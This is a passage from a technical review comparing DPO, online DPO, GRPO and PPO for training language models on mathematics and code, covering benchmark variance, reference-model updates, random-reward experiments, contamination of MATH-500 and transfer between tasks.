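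This can also distort a comparison between training methods. SFT on the chosen solutions would teach the model to write fractions, but DPO also makes the rejected decimals less likely, so it might change the format faster. The DPO model would then appear better at mathematics. Such effects can be large enough to matter, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Tülu 3* that the answer extraction method can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

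Weak program tests can inflate results in the same way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The DPO gains that Miao and colleagues reported are more convincing in this respect because they also appeared on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training generally cannot be used to identify which accepted answers are wrong. They propose auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

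## Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO compared on the same problems

PPO's lead over DPO on programming contests could come from its loss or from training on new samples generated during training. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these two factors on mathematics problems and found that DPO did about as well as GRPO once both learned from new samples.

### From offline to online training

The experiment uses one copy of the model to generate responses and another to learn from them. The researchers varied s, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the generating copy. With s = 1, training is online, because every response comes from the latest version of the model. In offline training, the generating copy never changes, so s is infinite. They also tested s = 10 and s = 100, which they call semi-online. A larger s can save time, because the generating copy can produce the responses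 for the next s updates in parallel.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the filtered NuminaMath collection, which has about 261,000 problems. Math-Verify checked the answers. For each problem, DPO trained on one pair of responses and GRPO trained on eight responses. All runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 50 answers to each problem. The paper calls the numbers in brackets standard errors.

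| Training | s | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

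On MATH-500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, while the methods that trained on newer samples gained between 9.8 and 11.5. Updating the copy of the model that generates the samples only every 100 training updates worked as well as updating it after every one.

The tie between online DPO and GRPO depends partly on settings. GRPO scored 55.7 on MATH-500 with four responses per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve. With only four, DPO would have led by three points. DPO needed adjustment too, because its training often diverged suddenly. Raising ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that makes updates smaller when gradients are small, reduced the problem. The higher ε may be why a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ worked here, although the Gemma models' reasoning had collapsed at that rate.

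### How precise the scores are

AMC23 has only 40 problems, from an American mathematics competition. If a model answers each problem once and solves 30 per cent of them, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.072, which is about 7 percentage points, or almost three problems.

The paper's "standard errors" are nearly as large, although each score is an average over 50 runs with different random seeds. The standard error of an average is the spread between single runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the 5.2 for online DPO on AMC23 were a standard error, single runs would have a spread of 5.2 × √50 = 37 points, about five times the binomial limit. The 5.2 must therefore be the spread between single runs, which makes the standard error 5.2 / √50 = 0.74.

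Averaging more runs reduces the error from sampling answers but not the error from the choice of problems, since another set of 40 might be easier. Let p_i be the probability that the model solves problem i in one attempt, p̄ the average of these probabilities and m the number of problems. The binomial variance then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{m}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

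The first sum gives the variance between runs on the same problems. The second estimates the variance from the choice of problems. Subtracting the published spread from the binomial variance gives these estimates for online DPO, in percentage points:

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 1,980 | 40 |
| Spread between single runs | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Error of the 50-run average | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
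| Error from the choice of problems | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

When two methods answer the same problems, part of the error in the last row cancels, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. The remaining error depends on how much the gap between the methods varies from problem to problem. If that gap had a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure chosen for illustration, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.9 points on MATH-500, 0.4 on NuminaMath and 3.2 on AMC23.

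By this standard, online DPO's lead over offline DPO is clear on MATH-500 (5.0 points) and NuminaMath (3.2), but not on AMC23 (4.1). The differences between online DPO and GRPO (0.6, 0.8 and −0.7 points) are too small to show that either method is better, so the paper's remark that online DPO is marginally ahead is weakly supported.

### Repeating the training

The 50 seeds also don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs, each of which would use different samples and produce a different model. Such variation may explain a dip in the semi-online results on MATH-500, where s = 10 scored 1.7 points below s = 100 and 1.5 below s = 1 for no obvious reason.

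Estimates of how much results vary between training runs differ widely. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the training seed produced roughly twice as much variance as sampling did. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one run and found a difference of 4.0 points on one benchmark and at most 2.1 on the others. But Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small model three times with each of three methods, and the average over five mathematics tests had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points.

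A standard calculation gives the number of training runs that each method needs:

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between training runs. For a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of 5 points in its reinforcement learning runs. With that σ, detecting a two-point improvement would take about 100 runs per method, and almost nobody does that many.

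If σ were 1 point in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, one run of each method would be enough to detect the five-point gap between offline and online DPO, but confirming the 0.6-point gap between online DPO and GRPO would take about 44 runs of each. The bracketed numbers in the paper's results can't be used as σ in this formula, because σ has to come from repeated training runs.

### Seeds, prompts and small test sets

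The way researchers run a test can also create an apparent gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the lowest and highest runs, because independent answers to 30 AIME problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and none in their detailed AIME results exceeds 8.9. Even so, one run can easily be two problems too high or too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

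Other settings matter as well:

- Changing the sampling temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved it by up to 8.
- The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware.
- Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format, and worse with the bare question.
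- A low limit on response length cut off long solutions and reduced accuracy.

One model scored 22.2 on AIME with one testing program and 17.7 with another. Each score averages only three runs, so sampling alone could explain much of the gap.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions. Many had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The developers of three of them, the Open-RS models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. In the retest, these three scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7 for the starting model. Over ten runs, the sampling error of such a difference is nearly three points, so none of these gains is convincing. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0, a gain of 8.3 points, or about three times the error.

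Reinforcement learning gave larger gains when it started from base models, which have had no instruction training. One such run, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 20.7 to 28.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 per cent on the 2025 AIME. The researchers attribute such differences to overfitting.

### The reference model also changed

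The offline and online DPO runs on mathematics also differed in their reference models. The researchers kept the reference model fixed in the offline run but updated it along with the generating copy in the semi-online and online runs. The fresh samples may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

Updating the reference model can restart DPO training that has almost stopped. A pair has little influence on training once its margin is large, and copying the current model into the reference model resets every margin to 0.

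*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured this effect in DPO runs that all used samples from the current model. The score was 50 with a fixed reference model, 68 when the reference was refreshed every 2,000 steps, and 73 when it was refreshed every 200 steps. Zhang and Zhang found a similar effect for their own method, GGPO, whose loss also uses the log-ratio between the trained and reference models. GGPO averaged 46.6 over five tests when the reference was refreshed every 160 updates, and 33.0 when it was fixed. GRPO scored between 42.4 and 42.6 either way.

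However, Lanchantin and colleagues also ran the comparison on chat prompts, with the reference model fixed in every run. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, offline DPO scored 38.2 and online DPO 50.4, with GPT-4o as judge. New samples therefore helped in chat without any updates to the reference model, but it is uncertain how much they helped in mathematics.

Online DPO with a fixed reference model was unstable on the mathematics problems. Responses became extremely short and accuracy fell, especially when training was faster. Early in training, the model's short responses were correct more often than its long ones, so training on the preference pairs may have made its responses shorter. The paper doesn't report a run with offline samples and a regularly refreshed reference, which would be a useful comparison.

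### How old the samples can be

Two other experiments suggest that DPO doesn't need new samples at every update. *Humanline* (2025) found that online DPO for instruction-following worked best with new samples every 32 steps. Sampling at every step was slower and gave worse results.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not try older samples with GRPO because they thought the theory for this case was unclear. Zhang and Zhang did, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. GRPO's average hardly changed when they increased the interval between refreshes from 8 to 64 updates, but it fell from 42.6 to 39.0 at 128. When they trained on a fixed pool of responses, GGPO raised MATH-500 accuracy to 59.8 per cent within 240 updates, but accuracy then declined even though the method refreshes its reference model. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a modified GRPO that generates responses only four times in 4,096 updates.

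### Training on mathematics, chat or both

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether online DPO on one kind of task helps with the other. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. GPT-4o was the judge for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
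|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. Training on chat after mathematics did even more damage, erasing the earlier gain and leaving the model well below its starting score. To get both skills from these recipes, it is therefore better to mix the tasks or train on mathematics last.

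The researchers conclude that neither mathematics training nor chat training transfers to the other task. That seems too strong for mathematics training, which raised the Arena-Hard score by 7.1 points. The 95 per cent intervals extend only about two points either way. Mathematics training after chat training raised the score by a further 11.9 points. But they note that both chat benchmarks include mathematics and programming prompts, so the gains may not reflect better conversation.

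They also state that the combined runs did better than single-task training on all four tests, but in their own figures, training on mathematics alone gave the best mathematics scores. The chat gains are hard to compare because the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000 and the run that ended with chat used 100,000.

### DPO and GRPO in 2026

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, argue that the models of Lanchantin and colleagues scored too low on MATH-500, below 60, to support strong conclusions. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, which solved 84.5 per cent of MATH-500 before training. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that, among other changes, skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Each score is an average over four answers per problem.

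| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.5 | 44.6 | 92.5 | 73.8 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 |
| DAPO | 63.2 | 46.3 | 93.5 | 82.5 | 49.2 | 35.8 | 61.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 59.6 | 46.6 | 93.5 | 78.0 | 37.5 | 31.7 | 57.8 |

Zhang and Stratos conclude from the averages that GRPO is significantly better than semi-online DPO. But GRPO's lead comes entirely from the two AIME sets, and DPO scored higher on the other four tests. The AIME sets together have only 60 problems but make up a third of the average. GRPO led by about two problems on the 2024 set and five on the 2025 set. DAPO, which has the better average of the two reinforcement learning methods, also scored far below GRPO on the 2025 set. The results are compatible with a tie between DPO and GRPO. The evidence that DAPO beats DPO is stronger, since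 DAPO scored at least as high on every test except Minerva, where it was 0.3 points behind.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) also found similar scores on GSM8K, 94.2 per cent for DPO and 93.7 per cent for online GRPO. This is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well, because the untrained model scored 94.0 per cent and neither method produced a measurable gain. On the 2026 AIME, GRPO solved six problems and DPO solved four.

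### Why PPO beat DPO on code

The mathematics results don't contradict the earlier ones on code, because the experiments differed in many ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Lanchantin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whole programs for contest problems | Final answers to mathematics problems |
| Starting model | Code Llama after SFT, up to 34 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Responses for DPO | Human programs, or model samples with a human solution when all samples failed | Only the model's own responses |
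| New samples | Throughout for PPO, few or none for DPO | Throughout for GRPO and online DPO |
| Reference model | Followed the trained model in PPO | Followed the trained model in online DPO, fixed in GRPO |
| Other help for reinforcement learning | Value model, batches of 512 | Eight responses per problem |

In both experiments, offline DPO did worse than a method that kept receiving new samples. The results conflict only if Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO on APPS counts as online training, which it resembles poorly because it used human-written solutions and few samples. The reference model may also matter, since in each experiment it followed the trained model in a method that did well (PPO in one, online DPO in the other).

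A dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons that covered both safety and helpfulness. After DPO on the existing comparisons, 71.8 per cent of the model's responses were safe. When the model instead wrote new responses in each round and a reward model labelled them, the figure reached 99.7 per cent after two rounds, about the same as PPO's 99.5 per cent. However, the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

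Task difficulty could also explain the difference. The Llama model solved about a third of the NuminaMath problems before training, far more than Code Llama managed on the harder contest problems. DPO might match reinforcement learning only when the model can produce enough correct responses of its own.

A decisive experiment would train the same model on hard contest problems with both DPO and GRPO, testing each method on a fixed pool of samples and on new samples generated throughout training. All four setups would use the same number of samples and the same schedule for refreshing the reference model, but each would have its own tuned learning rate and several training runs. Human solutions would be available to both methods or to neither. If DPO with new samples matched GRPO, the samples would explain most of PPO's earlier advantage. If it fell well behind, the loss function would be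 the more likely cause.

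## Random rewards and remembered answers on MATH-500

Shao, Li and colleagues replaced correct rewards with random ones, and one model still made most of its usual gain on MATH-500. A higher score after training on labelled answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the labels taught the model something. Nearly all the evidence on this question, including theirs, comes from RLVR with GRPO, not DPO.

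### Five rewards for the same problems

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR collection of problems. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and each response received a reward of 1 or 0. Only the reward rule differed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

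| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a majority vote known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The sampling error on 500 problems is about two points, so these gains are too large to be sampling error. Random rewards took longer than the others to raise the score. When the researchers changed the chance of a reward to 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent, the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points.

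On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random ones added 10.2. But on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were published after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the random, wrong-answer and format rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The effect of random rewards also depended on the model, with Llama and OLMo models gaining little or getting worse.

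### Learning from coin tosses

A random reward can change a model because GRPO turns any difference in reward into an update. Suppose coin tosses reward three of the eight solutions to the earlier divisor problem. Those three get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77, regardless of which are correct. Training then makes the three more likely and the five less likely. The next coin tosses change the model in some other direction, and on average these changes cancel. The model therefore keeps changing, but this alone doesn't explain why its accuracy would usually rise.

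Shao and colleagues suggest that the limit on changes in a token's probability, which GRPO takes from PPO, gives the wandering a direction. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, training stops pushing a token up once R exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing it down once R falls below 0.8. Inside that range, random upward and downward pushes still cancel. Outside it, only one of them remains:

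$$\text{average push on the token}\;\propto\;\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le R\le 1.2\\ -\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R>1.2\end{cases}$$

Here ∇_θR is the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely. Clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move, pushes a token with a probability of 0.02 back down once it rises above 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down but still pushes it up if it falls below 0.68. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

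### Code that nobody runs

Strengthening a model's existing habits raises its score only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program. It had no way to run the code, but it wrote the output itself (10.816653826391969) and correctly answered 3√13. Before training, about 65 per cent of its MATH-500 responses contained Python, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest.

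With random rewards, the share of responses containing Python rose to 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the score from 49.4 to about 59.5, which is roughly half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also traced the gain problem by problem and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58.3 per cent of it came from problems where the model had switched from words to code.

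Forcing the model to write code had a similar effect. When the researchers made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose to 64.4. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. That model never wrote code by itself, so random rewards had no such habit to strengthen. One OLMo model used code in 98 per cent of its responses but was right less often when it used code than when it didn't.

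Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld reward from any response containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Llama model improved on two kinds of logic puzzle with such uninformative rewards, although it rarely wrote code.

### Training without clipping

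The evidence on clipping conflicts. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards after disabling it, although some unclipped runs reached high scores by chance. They conjectured in 2025 that clipping explained the gains, but they present it as their explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the training with the same model, problems and main settings, and found that disabling clipping often improved the score, while enabling it could lower it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

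That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs. With random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero however large it is, while the correction pushes in a consistent direction, so even a small correction can matter over hundreds of updates. The runs are hard to reconcile, but chance may explain part of the disagreement, because Shao and colleagues' results without clipping varied greatly from run to run.

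Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the model matters more. If n_c of G responses are correct, correct rewards give those responses a total of n_c(G − n_c)/G above the group average. Random rewards lose some of this. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are, so random rewards cause a smaller loss for a model that is usually right. But the average loss equals the amount that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula can explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

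Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training collapsed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model gained less, although its pretraining data may have included the test. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not account for the gains. But they also report signs of contamination in the models from which this Llama model was derived, so the comparison shows only that contamination is not enough by itself.

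### Completing problems from memory

The MATH problems have been public since 2021, so a model may have read them, along with their solutions, during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by showing a model the beginning of a problem and asking it to continue. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B exactly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

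The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60 per cent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 release | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were new, Qwen answered 2 per cent correctly and Llama 1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had been trained on much of MATH-500. It doesn't show how much of the gain from random rewards came from recall, because a model can recall a problem and still have to work out the answer.

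To measure that, the researchers needed problems that no model had read. They wrote a program that generates sums from whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and called the resulting collection RandomCalculation. They trained models on 700 problems with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. The exact answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets completely right. A correct-or-wrong reward would therefore have been nearly always 0, so they used a graded one:

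$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,596, it receives none of the first half of the reward but almost all of the second, for a total of 0.499.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced slight gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They also accept the clipping argument and propose that clipping strengthens the tokens of remembered solutions.

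The comparison does not fully support their conclusion, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. RandomCalculation problems have no wording to interpret and require long, exact arithmetic, and writing Python without running it may help little with them. Any of these differences could explain why random rewards failed on them.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

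A reply published in October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems that cannot have leaked. Mao, Yu and colleagues used copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had released from many points in its training. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Copies from mid-training, when the developers had switched to more selective data, sometimes improved greatly with random rewards too.

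In one experiment, the researchers took a copy from the end of pretraining and another from shortly after the switch. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

| Responses written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
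| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from exactly the same data, so the gain also depends on the model's own state, not just on how many correct responses happen to earn a reward. Chen and colleagues' account would suggest that this number alone explains the gain.

The best runs are not typical. In the second row, the 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each. Identifying the best run also requires a test with known answers, so the 80 per cent result depends on correct answers even though the rewards contained none. The last row is better evidence, since the 15 runs other than the best still gained nearly 12 points on average.

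In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The model may have learned to respond to the instruction in a more useful way, which could include simply presenting the answer correctly, since it cannot have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions.

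### A low starting score

A model that only learns to present its answers differently can seem to have improved at mathematics if its score before training was low for non-mathematical reasons. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and several trained models scored lower than their own starting model did under proper test conditions. Chandak and colleagues suspect that poor answer extraction and other unsuitable test settings caused the low starting scores.

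*Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore's short review of the paper, gives the disputed scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 49.4 and 64.3. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official chat format. With plain questions, the untrained model scored about as well as it did after much of the training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves report that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text added 19.4 points without training.

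| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4 |
| Untrained, other test settings | 64.3 |
| Untrained, forced to begin with Python | 64.4 |
| Untrained, irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt | 68.8 |
| After random rewards | 70.8 |
| After correct rewards | 78.5 |

Against a baseline of 64.3, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. This comparison is slightly unfair to training, because some of the official results came from prompts that included worked examples. Even so, most of the 21.4-point gain reported for random rewards was available without training. Training with correct rewards still scored higher than every prompt, so prompting does not explain all of its effect.

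Gupta and Joshi consider it unresolved whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the results, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one may contribute. A model that was trained on the test problems and can answer them in several ways could improve under random rewards by using the best way more often.

### More correct answers or new ones

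If random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has, correct rewards may often do the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing the pass@k of base models with that of versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

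Both can happen if, for example, a base model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 over the two problems then rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 96 per cent on average and the trained model only 50 per cent.

The most serious objection is that many attempts give a model many chances to be right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that a base model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, a model guessing at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues recognised this risk, checked the reasoning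 in the base models' responses and found some valid solutions, so luck does not explain everything. A full answer would still need pass@k to count only sound solutions.

In the Goedel-Prover experiment, where Lean ruled out lucky guesses, the models trained with DPO and GRPO were still slightly ahead of the SFT model after 3,200 attempts. This suggests that neither method inevitably narrows a model's range.

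Several other results fit the view that training mostly changes how likely a model is to give answers it could already produce. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) summarises earlier work this way, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. However, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model on RandomCalculation. Sixteen attempts is few, and the untrained model might have matched the trained one with a thousand.

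Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two, pass@k with a large enough k shows no new ability. But for anyone who can make only a few attempts, or who has no verifier to pick out the correct one, the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

### Random labels for DPO

The clipping argument does not carry over to DPO, whose loss has no such limit. Random labels should also affect DPO differently. Suppose a coin toss decides which response in each pair is the chosen one, and let h again be the difference between the two implied rewards. The average loss is then

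$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(h)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is lowest at h = 0, where the model ranks the two responses exactly as the reference model does. Random labels would therefore pull the model back towards its starting point on average, whereas GRPO with random rewards and no KL penalty lets it drift away from it. However, a model that sees the same pairs many times could still memorise their random labels.

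The likelihood term in Iterative RPO changes this prediction because it makes the chosen response more likely even when that response was picked at random. Pang and colleagues sampled most of their responses at a temperature of 0.8, which favours what the model already tends to write. Training on those responses could strengthen those tendencies without clipping or correct labels, and might therefore raise a Qwen model's score.

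Published DPO runs with random labels on mathematics seem rare. In the closest experiment, by Lee and colleagues, DPO slightly improved a model even with inverted labels. Inverted labels quickly ruined the model that Wu and colleagues trained with GRPO.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as a control and testing on several model families. A DPO experiment could include such a control by training a second model on the same pairs for the same number of steps, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. If accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent with the real labels and to 60 per cent with random ones, the real labels would account for only about five points of the 15-point gain. Both runs would need a starting score measured with a suitable prompt.

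Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorised problems in the newer Qwen3 models, so the MATH-500 scores that Leng and colleagues and Zhang and Stratos report for such models may partly reflect recall. The gain that Lanchantin and colleagues measured with online DPO is less likely to reflect recall, because they trained a Llama model, and Llama-3.1-8B could complete few of the MATH-500 problems from memory. Problems published after a Qwen model's training data was collected give a fairer test, but a single AIME paper has too few problems to settle a close comparison.

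## Transfer between mathematics, code and conversation

Training the same model on a different subject is another useful control, besides random labels. In *Where and What to Reward?*, reinforcement learning on chat raised mathematics and programming scores almost as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes training with verifiers, used for mathematics and code, and preference optimisation, used for open-ended tasks, as two largely disconnected tracks. Comparisons between them usually change both the prompts and the reward, so they can't show which change mattered.

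*Where and What to Reward?* varies the training prompts and the reward one at a time. Every run uses PPO with nearly identical settings and trains on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes. The prompts come from the MATH training problems, a collection of web questions mostly about science and engineering, or UltraFeedback's chat prompts. The reward is based either on a verifier's check of the final answer or on a reward model's score for the whole response, which it produces without a reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so runs on them can use only the reward model.

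The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no instruction training. The AIME column covers the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. For the last two columns, another language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
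| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
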